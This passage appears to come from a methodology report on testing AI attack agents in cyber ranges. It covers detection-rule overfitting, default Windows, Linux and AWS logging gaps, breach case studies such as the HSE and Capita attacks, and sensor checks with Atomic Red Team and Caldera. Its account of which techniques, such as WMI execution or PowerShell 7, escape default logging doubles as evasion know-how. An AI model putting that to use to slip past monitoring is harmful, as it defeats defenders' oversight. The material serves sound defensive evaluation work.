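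The vendor has an interest in describing this as a growing problem, and the alerts come from its own customers, but the overlap in behaviour still matters for tests of AI attackers. Elastic now has a rule for AI tools that open sensitive files, such as cloud passwords and browser password databases. A company whose programmers use coding agents all day may add exceptions to that rule, and an AI attacker on a programmer's computer could then open those files without triggering it.

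A range that represents a software company should therefore have at least one coding agent doing ordinary work during the attack. Testers could give it the same model as the attacking agent and similar tools. If the rules flag the two agents equally often, they are detecting the use of an AI agent and would be little help in finding the attack.

### Rules written after watching the agent

Suppose an AI agent saves stolen passwords in a file called out7.txt, and a tester who has watched the attack writes a detection rule that looks for that filename. The rule will catch this attack in the stored records but may never catch another, because it is overfitted to an accidental detail of the attack the tester studied.

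Most cases of fitting rules to the agent are harder to spot than a rule that matches its filename. A tester might see the agent try 12 passwords a minute and set the rule's threshold at 10, or remove an exception because the agent used it. Each change could be sensible, but the final score no longer measures how well the rules would detect an attack their author hadn't seen. Prinos and Brush's study has this limit by design, because it tested each new choice of policies against the same attack program that had informed the choice.

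Companies still have to learn from attacks they missed, and they can do it well. At NCSA, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without triggering a network alert, so the team wrote new rules to detect mining. When someone later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, the rules produced one alert among nearly 25,000 that day. This was a fair test because the team had written the rules in response to a different incident. However, one success doesn't show how often such rules raise false alarms.

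Testers of AI agents can keep the same separation. With 50 stored runs, they could use 20 to write and adjust the rules and score only the other 30. Runs by the same model often use the same tools or folders, so it is safer to reserve all the runs of at least one model for scoring. If the rules detect 90% of steps in the runs used to write them and 40% in the reserved runs, 40% is the better estimate of their detection rate against a new attack.

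Before the scoring runs, testers should save the rules together with their thresholds, severity cut-offs and exceptions, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the rules, but anyone who later receives the files can use it to check that nobody changed them. Naming the rule set is not enough to identify the rules used, because SigmaHQ's *Releases* shows that the Sigma project adds, rewrites and removes rules.

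Testers should then publish the files themselves after the last run, if the licence allows it. This is easy for Sigma's rules but harder for Carbon Black's, which the company shares only with its customers. Virkud and colleagues needed its permission to use them. Public tests of commercial products have a similar gap. According to Prinos and Brush, MITRE's results don't disclose which policy changes vendors make to improve their scores.

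Even when the rules in each set are fixed, a laboratory that scores a run under five sets and reports only one can pick the result it prefers, so it should name its main set in advance and report the others too. The comparison is fairer if every set produces false alarms at the same rate. Testers could adjust each set until it raises about 20 false alarms a day on the range's ordinary activity, then measure how much of the attack it catches.

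Using several rule sets also makes it easier to compare agents. If one model triggers fewer alerts than another under the vendor's defaults, the low-noise set and every rule at once, it is probably stealthier. If the order changes from set to set, testers should check which rules caused the change before they rank the models. The order may change, for example, because one model uses Impacket while the other writes its own tools.

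## Which events the operating system logs by default

Elastic's rule for suspicious WMI commands checks the command line of each program that WMI starts. By default, Windows doesn't log command lines or even that a program started, so the rule has nothing to check in a SIEM that relies on Windows' own logs. Elastic's *Audit Process Creation And Command Line* therefore tells customers who use these logs for detection to turn on command-line recording. On a range without that setting, the rule would miss an AI agent's suspicious WMI commands even if the agent didn't try to hide them.

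The default logging settings matter most in ranges that run Wazuh or another log-based system, and wherever testers plan to apply rules to stored Windows logs later. EDR products depend on these settings much less because they collect their own records.

### What Windows records

Microsoft's *Audit Policy Recommendations* gives one set of defaults for client and server versions of Windows. The table compares the main defaults with the settings that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends in *Windows event logging and forwarding*.

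| Record | Windows default | Australian recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and failed logons | On | On |
| New services (event 7045) | On | On |
| Changes to user accounts | Successes only | Successes and failures |
| Program starts (event 4688) | Off | On, unless Sysmon records them |
| Command lines of those programs | Off | On |
| Text of PowerShell scripts (event 4104) | Only scripts with certain suspicious words | All scripts |
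| Access to shared folders | Off | On |
| Reads of LSASS's memory | Off | On |
| Size of the Security log | 20 MB, then new events overwrite old ones | 2 GB |

Windows has separate settings for logging program starts and their command lines. Microsoft's *Policy CSP ADMX_AuditSettings* explains that the command-line setting works only when process creation auditing is on. If testers turn on auditing alone, the log will show that PowerShell started, but not its command line. If they turn on only the command-line setting, the log will show neither.

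Even if nobody has turned on script logging, PowerShell logs any script that contains a word from its built-in list of suspicious terms (Perez, 2026, *Building a Detection Foundation*). A well-known hacking script will probably match, but a new one may not, which favours an agent that writes its own scripts. PowerShell 7, a separate and newer version, writes nothing to the Windows log until an administrator registers it as a source of events, according to Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows*. It then uses its own log, so a SIEM that collects only the older version's log could miss an agent that switches to PowerShell 7.

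Perez calls PowerShell logging the second most important data source that companies probably aren't capturing. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it but rates it low in value and high in noise. A range has few machines and each run lasts only hours, so testers can record every script and decide afterwards whether the records helped.

Microsoft's table is blank for changes to directory objects other than accounts and groups, even in the column of stronger recommendations, and the Australian guide has no setting for them. An agent that takes over a domain may change such objects, for instance by giving an ordinary account the right to copy password hashes from a domain controller. Testers should turn on auditing of directory changes themselves and check that it covers the objects an intruder would target.

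Recent versions of Windows mark LSASS, a process from which attackers can steal passwords, for auditing by default, but they log no event until someone turns on kernel object auditing. Windows also logs successful changes to the audit policy by default, so an agent that switches off logging will often leave at least one record.

### When the log overwrites itself

Logging more events without enlarging the log can leave less evidence. Cyber Triage's *Configuring Your System for IR Windows Logging* describes a client who had enabled every auditing option but kept the default log size, so the Security log covered only the last 30 minutes.

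With that client's settings and event rate, a machine's log would contain only the end of a fifteen-hour run like those on Zero Energy. The Australian guide recommends 2 GB, about 100 times the default, which would hold roughly 51 hours of events at the same rate. The guide accepts the default size where storage is limited, provided the machine forwards its logs elsewhere.

Log volume also helps explain why companies leave many settings off. Splunk's *A Data-Driven Approach to Windows Advanced Audit Policy* notes that Windows can't filter individual events within an audit subcategory by default. A company that wants one useful event may have to store many others with it.

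### Linux and Amazon's cloud

A standard Ubuntu server logs logins and the commands that users run as administrator through sudo. It doesn't log the other programs they start. Recording those takes an extra tool such as auditd, which Ubuntu doesn't install by default.

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, records more by default. Its CloudTrail service keeps 90 days of management events, such as console logins and permission changes. It doesn't log reads of individual files in S3 storage unless the customer turns this on, so an agent with a valid login could copy a company's documents without CloudTrail recording which ones.

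### What the hardened baselines add

Microsoft publishes security baselines, which are sets of recommended settings that administrators can download and apply. The baselines recently added the logging of command lines. Neowin's *Windows Server 2025 security baseline to get more frequent updates, streamlines settings* reports that an update to the server baseline turned on this logging for domain controllers and member servers. In *Windows 11, version 25H2 security baseline*, Munck (2025) announced the same change for Windows 11 that September.

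Aaron Margosis of the software company Tanium explained in a comment on Munck's post that Microsoft had previously made no recommendation because people too often put passwords in command lines. The attacker in Alias Robotics' April study did get an administrator password from logged commands.

The Windows 11 baseline also sets Defender's rule against PsExec and WMI commands to audit mode. A company that follows the baseline would record an agent's remote command but wouldn't block it. Microsoft has since released a baseline for version 26H2, so "Microsoft baseline" is too vague to describe a range's settings.

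The CIS Benchmarks, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, also require logging command lines. Tenable's *Ensure 'Include command line in process creation events' is set to 'Enabled'* lists that setting under Level 1, the benchmarks' basic tier. The benchmarks also require PowerShell script block logging, as Tenable's *18.10.87.1 Ensure 'Turn on PowerShell Script Block Logging' is set to 'Enabled'* shows. Malware Archaeology's *Windows LogScale Logging Cheat Sheet* (2024) argues that the benchmarks still don't require enough logging to investigate incidents.

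The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with CISA and agencies from seven other countries, is broader and less specific, covering Windows, Linux and cloud services. It recommends logging the use of ordinary tools that intruders often misuse, such as PowerShell on Windows and curl on Linux, as well as all administrative operations in the cloud. It also warns that default retention periods are often too short, because discovering an incident can take up to 18 months.

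The joint guidance ranks user computers tenth among 16 log sources for an ordinary company network, below servers, firewalls and administrators' workstations. But Microsoft warns against monitoring only servers and domain controllers, because the first signs of an intrusion often appear on workstations. If an agent starts on an office computer, a range that collects that computer's logs may detect the agent earlier than a company that followed the ranking and ran out of money before it could collect logs from user computers.

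Some logging defaults are improving even on machines where no baseline has been applied. Munck reports that Windows 11 25H2 records more detail about NTLM, an older login method that lets an intruder log on with a stolen password hash. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Hardening Microsoft Windows 11 Workstation (25H2)* (2026) added this logging, and a domain-wide version of it, to its recommendations in January.

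### Sysmon becomes part of Windows

Windows 11 now includes Sysmon, which administrators previously had to download. Microsoft's *Releasing Windows 11 Builds 26100.7918 and 26200.7918 to the Release Preview Channel* (2026) announced the built-in version for preview users on 17 February. It reached ordinary users with the March 2026 update, according to TurboGeek's *Windows 11 Now Has Built-In Sysmon*.

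It is off by default. An administrator has to turn on an optional Windows feature and then run a command that installs the service. Until someone does both, a fully updated Windows 11 computer records no more program starts than before. Testers who want to imitate a typical company shouldn't assume that it has taken these steps.

Sysmon's default configuration doesn't record network connections either, so testers who want them need to supply their own configuration file. Elastic's *Windows Audit Policies* warns that Sysmon can produce a lot of data and slow the machine if nobody adapts the configuration. The Australian Signals Directorate rates Sysmon very high for both value and noise, and recommends Windows' own process logging only where an organisation can't install Sysmon.

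The built-in version of Sysmon should make ranges easier to share, because a second laboratory can get the same version by installing the same Windows build. But Microsoft updates built-in Sysmon through monthly Windows updates, so any of those updates may change it.

### How many rules the defaults can support

Yamato Security, a Japanese group that makes free log-analysis tools, estimates that default Windows logging can support only about 10–20% of Sigma's detection rules. According to DEV.co's *EnableWindowsLogSettings*, a summary of the group's logging project, fully configuring Windows' built-in logging raises the share to about 75%, and Sysmon makes about 1,382 more rules usable.

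DEV.co doesn't explain how the group calculated these figures, which are hard to reconcile. *Mind the Gaps*, by two of the group's developers, Takahashi and Mathis (2025), describes a tool that uses more than 4,000 Sigma rules. If the total is about 4,000 and built-in logs support 75% of them, only about 1,000 would need Sysmon. The 1,382 probably includes rules that can use either source, since Yamato Security's *hayabusa-rules* project converts many Sysmon rules to work with built-in Windows logs. A SIEM without those conversions might support fewer than 75% of the rules with built-in logs.

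The estimate is still useful as a warning that default logging disables most of the rule set, but it isn't a detection rate, because one rule about logons might catch an agent that would have avoided hundreds of rules about program starts.

Testers can measure their own range with Yamato Security's *WELA (Windows Event Log Auditor)* instead of relying on the estimate. The tool reads a machine's audit settings, compares them with recommendations from Microsoft, Australia or Yamato itself, and counts the Sigma rules that each category of events can support.

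### One stolen password under two logging policies

Suppose an agent on an office computer uses an administrator's password to copy a program to a file server and install it there as a service. The program runs a short PowerShell script that lists the server's users and contains none of the suspicious words. The hardened column below combines Microsoft's recommended audit policy with the Australian settings for shared folders, command lines and PowerShell.

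| Event on the file server | What it shows | Default | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4624 | The administrator's account logged on from the office computer | Yes | Yes |
| 5140 | The account opened a shared folder on the server | No | Yes |
| 7045 | A new service appeared, with the path of its program | Yes | Yes |
| 4697 | The same service, with the logon ID of the account that installed it | No | Yes |
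| 4688 | The program and then PowerShell started, with their command lines | No | Yes |
| 4104 | The text of the script | No | Yes |

A rule that matches a network logon followed by a new service could fire under either policy. But with the defaults, an analyst investigating the alert would find no record of what the script did.

If the agent ran the same script through WMI, it would not need the service or the copied program. Under the default policy, Windows would then record only the logon out of the events in the table. Under the hardened policy, it would still record WMI starting PowerShell, the command line and the script. An agent that uses WMI could therefore look much stealthier than one that installs services, only because the range used default logging.

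Testers can estimate results under both hardened and default logging from one run. They can record the attack with hardened logging, score it, then remove every event that the operating system wouldn't have logged by default and score it again. If the simulated company doesn't forward its logs, testers should also delete the oldest events from each Security log once it passes 20 MB. The second score is an approximation, because an agent that checks the audit policy might have behaved differently on a machine with less logging.

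### What a test report should state

Two laboratories can run the same rules against the same agent and get different stealth scores because their machines log different events. A report needs at least the following details for readers to tell whether that happened:

- The operating system version of each machine, and the name and version of any baseline the testers applied.
- The audit policy actually in force. On Windows, testers can export it with the auditpol command, which is safer than listing the settings they meant to apply, because a domain policy may have overridden them.
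- Whether the machines recorded command lines and PowerShell scripts, including scripts run in PowerShell 7.
- The Sysmon version and configuration file, or a statement that Sysmon was off.
- The maximum size of each log, and whether it overwrote any events during the attack run.
- Which logs each machine forwarded, and which events the forwarding filters left out. The Australian guide's own filters, for example, leave Kerberos logons on the local machine because they are so noisy.
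- For Linux machines, any audit rules that record program starts, and for cloud accounts, whether the logs include reads of stored files.

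## How real organisations configure their tools, on the evidence of breaches

Few organisations publish their security settings, but official investigations of breaches describe some of them in detail. The organisations investigated had usually bought more protection than Windows provides by default. However, they had left it off some machines, set it to record attacks without blocking them, or failed to read its alerts. A range that leaves every security product at its default settings may therefore not resemble an ordinary company.

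### Ireland's health service, 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services and has more than 70,000 computers and other devices. On 18 March 2021, an employee opened a malicious Excel file from a phishing email, which gave an attacker access to the employee's computer. On 31 March, antivirus software on that computer detected Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling machines remotely, and Mimikatz, which steals passwords. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* reports that the software was in monitor mode, and IT World Canada's *How falling for a phishing email led to a crippling ransomware attack* adds that it therefore didn't block the malicious commands.

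Nobody at the HSE opened an investigation. On 7 May the attacker reached the HSE's servers, and over the next five days broke into seven hospitals. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), commissioned by the HSE's board, lists several more warnings from that week. One hospital found malicious activity on a domain controller on 10 May. Another passed alerts to the HSE's central IT office on 12 May, and the next day the HSE's antivirus provider emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. At 1 a.m. on 14 May, the attacker launched ransomware. The HSE shut down all its IT systems and took more than four months to recover.

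PwC found that nobody monitored the antivirus product effectively, and that the first infected computer hadn't received new malware signatures for over a year. The software still recognised both tools, probably because criminals had used them for years. The HSE had about 15 cybersecurity staff, including two students, for a health service of more than 130,000 employees.

In a stealth test, the alert on 31 March would count as a detection 44 days before the ransomware. It made no difference to the HSE, because the software didn't block the tools and nobody acted on the alert.

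### Capita, 2023

Capita, a British outsourcing company, had much better tools. It ran an EDR product and a SIEM, and had a SOC that it also sold as a service to other organisations. The UK data protection regulator's *Penalty Notice* (ICO, 2025) gives the timeline of a ransomware attack on the company in March 2023.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file |
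| 22 March, 08:00 | The EDR product raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | A second alert warns the SOC that it has missed its response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs on as a domain administrator |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Capita's security platform detects malware decrypting passwords saved in the computer's browsers |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the computer |
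| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out |
| 31 March, from 00:22 | The attacker launches ransomware |

The attacker took data on 6.66 million people, and in October 2025 Capita agreed to pay a £14 million penalty.

Capita's SOC isolated the first computer 58 hours after the alert. By then, the attacker had controlled a domain administrator's account for more than two days. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or at the latest within four, would probably have confined the attack to one computer. At its median speed on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra could have finished almost four runs in 58 hours.

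Capita aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, it managed between 19% and 29% each month. It told the ICO that the SOC had been dealing with an unusually high number of alerts, and in March the number of high-priority alerts was double the average for the previous six months. But the SOC responded to an even smaller share within an hour in January, when there were fewer alerts. The SOC often had only one analyst on a shift.

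The ICO also looked up 16 other companies that sell SOC services. Their targets for responding to similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over an hour. These are advertised targets, and Capita's target was also an hour, so testers shouldn't use them as estimates of how quickly real teams respond.

It is less clear what the EDR product did by itself. Capita told the ICO that the product had stopped the malicious process immediately. The penalty notice notes that Capita hadn't mentioned this in earlier answers, and that the attacker's tools had reached the computer anyway. The ICO accepts in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) that "some immediate automated action" took place. Either way, a person had to isolate the computer. The ICO argued that a correctly configured product would have raised the alert to the highest priority and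 dealt with the threat, but it based this partly on the vendor's data sheet, which is weak evidence of what the product can do in practice.

### What CISA's red teams found

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published on 21 November 2024, describes the results of a three-month exercise at a US critical infrastructure organisation. CISA's red team, a group that attacks an organisation with permission, took over the Windows domain. It also carried out provocative actions to see how the organisation would respond. Some of the results appear below, along with an earlier phishing attempt.

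| Red team's action | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ran malicious programs through a phishing email | The organisation's defences stopped them, but nobody read the EDR alert |
| Added a new account to the domain administrators | No alert, because someone had switched it off |
| Used a domain administrator's account to run commands on other machines through PsExec | No response that the red team could identify |
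| Connected a domain controller to an outside machine over unencrypted HTTP | No response that the red team could identify |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | The endpoint product removed it |
| Sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data out | A proxy probably blocked the first attempt, but the data got out in 100 MB pieces |

The PsExec test closely resembles the stolen-password attack on a file server, and the organisation didn't appear to notice the test. When the organisation switched the administrator alert back on and the red team repeated the action, the alert appeared. A tester who had installed the same product with that alert enabled would have seen it the first time.

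Other defences were missing or incomplete. Some machines with an old operating system had no EDR, and the red team stayed on them undetected for months. The organisation had never properly set up an IDS in the zone between its public servers and its internal network. It had installed a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website, to protect a server with a known flaw. But the firewall only monitored requests, so attackers could still exploit the flaw.

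By default, Linux stops an administrator of one machine from having full access to files on a shared network drive. The organisation had turned this protection off to support a few old systems, which let the red team read hundreds of users' files. The organisation had also kept a default in Windows Server 2012 R2 that lets ordinary users see who belongs to a machine's administrator groups, which helped the red team choose accounts to attack.

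The defenders did better on Linux. After CISA told them about the flaw, they found much of the red team's activity there and removed most of its access. They also noticed someone using an administrator's login key at unusual times. The two sides eventually agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the red team and only report what they saw, so not every failure to block was a mistake. The red team also couldn't see everything the organisation did in response.

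CISA (2023) reports that a large organisation with mature security detected nothing in an earlier exercise, even when the red team tried to provoke a response. In the 2026 exercises that The Hacker News reported, one of two SOCs detected and contained the initial intrusion. Four organisations are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the results show that a mature security programme doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an intruder.

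A real intrusion at a US federal agency followed a similar course. CISA (2025) reports that attackers broke into one of the agency's public servers on 11 July 2024. On 15 July the agency's EDR product detected a tool the attackers were using to route their traffic, but nobody saw the alert. The attackers also used a web server that had no endpoint protection. The SOC discovered the intrusion on 31 July, 16 days after the missed alert, when the EDR product raised several alerts on a database server.

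### When detect-only mode is good practice

Detect-only mode can also be part of a careful rollout. Microsoft advises running each Defender policy in audit mode for 30 days before blocking anything, and Prinos and Brush point out that a company can responsibly make only a few such changes in each 30-day cycle. Defender has more than 100 baseline settings, so a company that introduced three a month would need almost three years to get through 100 of them. A well-run company might therefore have some policies in audit mode at any time, as Microsoft's own Windows 11 baseline does.

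This is consistent with AV-Comparatives' view that most companies leave blocking switched on, because a product can block known malware while some of its optional rules only record what they detect. Testers who put a whole product in detect-only mode are imitating a much weaker setup, closer to the HSE's. A more realistic imitation of most companies would leave the product's standard blocking on and put only the newer or riskier rules in audit mode.

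Audit mode is useful only if somebody reads the results. A company partway through Microsoft's 30-day period is supposed to check the records for false alarms, and might well notice an intruder in them. The HSE had no effective monitoring, so its antivirus software could have stayed in monitor mode for years without anyone learning from it.

### What incident-response companies report

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, publishes yearly statistics from its cases. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and shows who first noticed each intrusion.

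| Who noticed first | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, by announcing it | 14% | 44% |

In almost half of all cases, the organisation first heard about the intrusion from somebody else, though its own tools may still have recorded it. The HSE's attack would probably belong in the bottom row because the organisation learned of it from the ransomware, even though its antivirus software had detected the attacker's tools weeks earlier. The Mandiant figures measure whether organisations noticed intrusions, which depends on their staff as well as their tools.

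The time that attackers spend inside a network before anyone notices is similarly hard to interpret. Mandiant's median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares the 57 days that the HSE took to detect its attack with an average of 207 days. The HSE detected the attack only because the attacker launched the ransomware, so its shorter time doesn't show that it was better at detection. If the attacker had waited another month, the HSE would have looked slower with the same defences.

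Mandiant also describes intruders who target equipment that can't run EDR, such as firewalls and the hypervisors that host virtual machines. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives them continued access, stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intrusion, they could no longer find out how it began. A range with EDR on every machine lacks this blind spot, but testers could add it by including a network appliance that the AI agent can attack and the EDR product can't monitor.

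Sophos (2026) analysed 661 cases in 70 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. Some were emergency investigations, and others involved customers who already paid Sophos to monitor their networks. In a post about the report, Sophos writes that missing telemetry continued to make attacks hard to spot, and that organisations often failed to block categories of tools that attackers are known to misuse. BriefGlance's *Identity Attacks Surge as Ransomware Groups Proliferate*, a short summary of the same report, adds that the number of cases with logs missing because organisations hadn't kept them long enough doubled in a year. It also reports that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, when a SOC with one analyst per shift, or none at night, would be least able to respond.

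Logs can be missing because of the attacker rather than poor settings. According to Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases*, logs were missing in 42% of the cases in an earlier Sophos study, and attackers had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those. Attackers therefore account for missing logs in about 34% of all the cases, which leaves only about 8% with another cause, such as an organisation never turning the logs on. Testers who want to imitate missing logs should treat logs that were off before the attack as a property of the range, and count logs that the agent deleted in the agent's results.

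Picus's simulated attacks give the most direct measure of working configurations, and only 14% of the attacks raised an alert. This fits the breach reports, in which organisations missed much of what the attackers did. However, Picus counted the alerts that systems raised, so its figure doesn't cover failures like Capita's, where the alert appeared within minutes but the SOC didn't act on it.

### Which organisations the evidence leaves out

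If the ICO is right that a quick response would have contained the attack on Capita, a quick response would also have prevented the penalty notice. Suppose 100 companies receive the same alert, 90 isolate the computer within an hour, and ten ignore the alert and suffer a serious breach. Investigators will write reports on some of the ten, and a tester who reads only those reports could wrongly conclude that companies always ignore alerts.

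Breach reports usually leave out defences that worked. The HSE review includes a small exception, in which one hospital and Ireland's Department of Health stopped attacks on their own networks on 13 May 2021. The review covers them only because the HSE itself was breached.

Breach reports also omit undiscovered intrusions, and private companies can often keep a breach's details confidential. Most of the public evidence therefore concerns government bodies and large regulated companies whose defences failed visibly.

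Red-team exercises don't have quite the same bias, because CISA doesn't wait for a breach before testing an organisation. But organisations ask for these exercises, so those tested may take security more seriously than most, and CISA may prefer to publish the exercises with the most useful lessons.

The companies behind the statistics all benefit when readers worry about their defences. Mandiant sells investigations and security advice, Sophos sells the round-the-clock monitoring it recommends, and Picus sells the simulated attacks that expose the gaps. Their customers aren't typical either. An organisation that pays for regular attack simulations probably has better defences than one that has never tested them, so the average company might do worse than Picus's 14%. Mandiant's cases are skewed the other way, because a company whose tools stop an intruder in the first hour has little reason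 to call in investigators. High tech, finance, business services and healthcare together accounted for more than half of Mandiant's investigations, according to the full edition of its report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

### Above the defaults in tools, below them in coverage

Large organisations probably have better defences than default settings would give them, but they also have gaps that a small range with a default installation wouldn't have. Capita, for example, had a SIEM, a SOC and written procedures, none of which are part of a default Windows installation. But settings can't protect a machine that doesn't have the product, or determine how soon an analyst reads an alert. A range with EDR on every machine, where testers count each alert as a detection, is therefore likely to be better defended than any of the breached organisations described here, even with default settings.

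Testers can add the gaps from these cases to a range one at a time.

| Gap | Where it occurred | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines without endpoint protection | CISA's red-team exercise and the federal agency | Leave one old server and one public web server without it |
| Antivirus that only records | The HSE | Put antivirus on office computers in detect-only mode |
| An alert that someone switched off | CISA's red-team exercise | Disable the alert for new domain administrators |
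| A slow response | Capita | Assume that nobody acts until some time after the first alert |

Testers can address the last gap without another attack run. They can take the time of the first alert from a stored run and check what the agent controlled one hour, four hours and 58 hours later. In Capita's case, the attacker had not taken over a domain administrator's account after four hours, but had 21 minutes later. Reporting all three results would show how much an agent's success depends on a slow response.

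A range that combined all four gaps would represent an unusually careless organisation, and nearly any agent would look stealthy in it. Testers should also run the agent in a version without the gaps, because some organisations read their alerts and keep their tools working.

The evidence is thinnest for small businesses, which rarely appear in official investigations. Many probably have no SOC, and a few Windows machines with built-in antivirus and default logging might represent them quite well, but these reports contain too little evidence to confirm it. There is also little public evidence about the best-defended companies, such as large banks that catch most intruders early. Testers who want to know how an AI agent would fare against those companies would have to ask them for their settings.

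## Checking that the sensors work before the AI runs

Testers who copy a company's monitoring gaps into a range need to know that they haven't added others by accident. If an AI agent takes over a file server and no alert appears, a commercial sensor may never have received its policy, or someone may have forgotten to forward the Sysmon log to Wazuh. In a range that only records activity, a full disk may have stopped the packet capture. Testers can find such faults by carrying out known attacks before the AI runs and checking what each one leaves in the logs.

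### How often detection fails silently

Each year from 2021 to 2025, CardinalOps published the average share of SIEM rules that can never fire. The share was 25% in 2021 (BetaNews, *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk*, 2021), 15% in 2022 (SC Magazine, *SIEMs not detecting a huge percentage of MITRE ATT&CK techniques*), about 12% in 2023 (IT Security Demand), more than 18% in 2024 (Security Boulevard, *We Love What’s Broken … Yes, This Of Course Means SIEM!*, 2024) and 13% in 2025. The causes hardly changed over that time. Log sources didn't send the required data, or the SIEM failed to extract fields.

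These figures do not improve steadily, and they may have changed partly because CardinalOps examined different organizations' SIEMs. Whiting (2026), in *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations*, reports that Cribl, which sells software for processing and routing log data, is buying CardinalOps. Both companies benefit when customers worry about missing logs.

Conifers, another security vendor, reviewed 14,652 detections in its customers' tools and judged that 47% in the average organisation needed attention. That figure isn't comparable with the 13%, because it includes duplicate rules and rules that fire too often. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) describes three other faults that can stop a rule from firing: faulty logic, missing telemetry, and a search of the wrong table. The customers' dashboards still showed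 all of these rules as deployed.

A detection rule that works in one network may not work in another. *KQL Detection of the Week* (Hanley, 2026) discusses 22 rules written in the query language of Microsoft's security tools. More than half depend on a field, event type or risk score that may not exist in a given network, and they fail without an error message when it is missing.

Detection rules can fail because of performance problems as well as missing logs. In Picus's simulated attacks, performance problems made up 49% of the faults in detection rules, up from 24% in the previous report, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*. A rule that works on a quiet range might therefore fail on a busy one, so testers should check their rules while the simulated staff are at work.

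### How an atomic test works

Atomic Red Team is a free public library of atomic tests, small scripted actions that each reproduce one ATT&CK technique. Each technique has a folder with the commands for one or more tests. Testers can paste in the commands by hand or use Invoke-Atomic, a companion program that runs them on Windows, macOS and Linux.

In *Invoke-Atomic leaves the nest*, Donohue demonstrates a test that steals credentials by copying LSASS memory with ProcDump, a Microsoft troubleshooting tool.

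| Part | In this test |
|---|---|
| Prerequisite | ProcDump is on the machine |
| Command | ProcDump copies LSASS's memory to a file |
| Expected record | ProcDump starts, opens LSASS's memory and creates the file |
| Clean-up | Delete the file |

In Donohue's demonstration, the test fails at first because ProcDump isn't installed. A tester who looked only at the SIEM would find no sign of credential theft and might conclude that the sensor wasn't working. Invoke-Atomic can check for the prerequisite and install it, and the test then runs.

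The test files don't list the expected records. Atomic Red Team's *Getting started* tells users to note what, if anything, their security tool collects. Testers of AI agents should write down the expected records before running the command, or they may accept any nearby log entry as a success.

Sometimes a detection tool reacts to the test kit instead of the attack. Donohue warns that the library's files can set off antivirus alerts just by being on the machine, and notes that users can install Invoke-Atomic without them. The command that starts a test may also contain the technique's ATT&CK number, as *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* points out, so an AI model that reviews the logs could identify the technique from that number alone.

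Preparing a machine for Atomic Red Team tests can create a Defender exclusion, which may cause Defender to miss an attack it would normally catch. LimaCharlie's *Atomic Red Team*, a guide to running the tests through the company's security platform, describes a clean-up step that removes this exclusion. The clean-up can partly fail, so testers should check that the exclusion is gone before they start the AI agent.

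### Chains of steps in Caldera

Caldera, a tool originally developed at MITRE, runs whole attacks instead of single actions. The user picks a set of steps, which Caldera calls abilities, and a central server sends them to small programs on the target machines. Caldera's *Learning the terminology* explains that a component called the planner can order the steps based on what earlier ones found. For example, if one step finds a password, a later one can use it to log on to the file server.

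Such a chain can test a rule that needs several events, such as a network logon followed by a new service. It is less useful for finding a broken sensor, because a failure at the third step may prevent all the later ones from running. Caldera also takes more preparation, because the operator has to configure the target network and supply details such as addresses, passwords and file paths (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, *ARENA*, 2026).

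*CyberClear* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents reconstruct attacks from evidence, uses Atomic Red Team to reproduce individual steps and Caldera to reproduce chains of dependent steps. Sysmon, Linux's audit system and Zeek record the activity. Testers of attack agents could follow the same order, first checking each sensor with atomic tests, then running a few chains to check the rules that link events.

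By default, Caldera deletes the program it used for a step once the step is complete, according to Caldera's *Basic Usage*. The file may be gone, so testers should look for the record of its creation.

### Building a coverage table

A coverage table lists the attack techniques that a range allows, the types of machine an agent could use them on, and what the sensors did when testers tried each one.

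1. List the techniques. A range with a planned attack path supplies most of them. For one like Zero Energy, which has no planned path, testers have to start with a guess and add whatever the agent used in its first runs. They should include quiet techniques such as listing accounts and shared folders, because Picus found that security tools blocked only about one in ten attempts at quiet discovery and collection.
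2. Choose a test for each technique on each type of machine. The Atomic Red Team website now shows when contributors last updated each test and which techniques have none, according to Red Canary (2026), the company behind the library. Testers have to write the missing ones themselves. If a Windows computer attacks a Linux server, the test belongs under Linux, because Red Canary labels tests by the system they run against.
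3. Run the test and confirm from its output that the action worked. Invoke-Atomic saves the details of each test in a file that testers can compare with their logs.
4. Mark the outcome as no record, record only, alert or block.

Testers should check the command's output as well as the product's log to tell whether an action was blocked. In Prinos and Brush's study, Defender left no matching record of two of the 15 blocked actions.

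The label "record only" should come with a note on what the record contains. Barbieri and colleagues wrote out the same five-stage attack in three log formats and gave it to two simple automated defenders. Both detected all five stages in every format. But in a format that stored programs and their network connections in separate rows, one defender couldn't identify the program responsible for two of the stages. The other defender found that evidence by joining the rows. Testers should check that they can trace each record to a program and an account before they rely on it.

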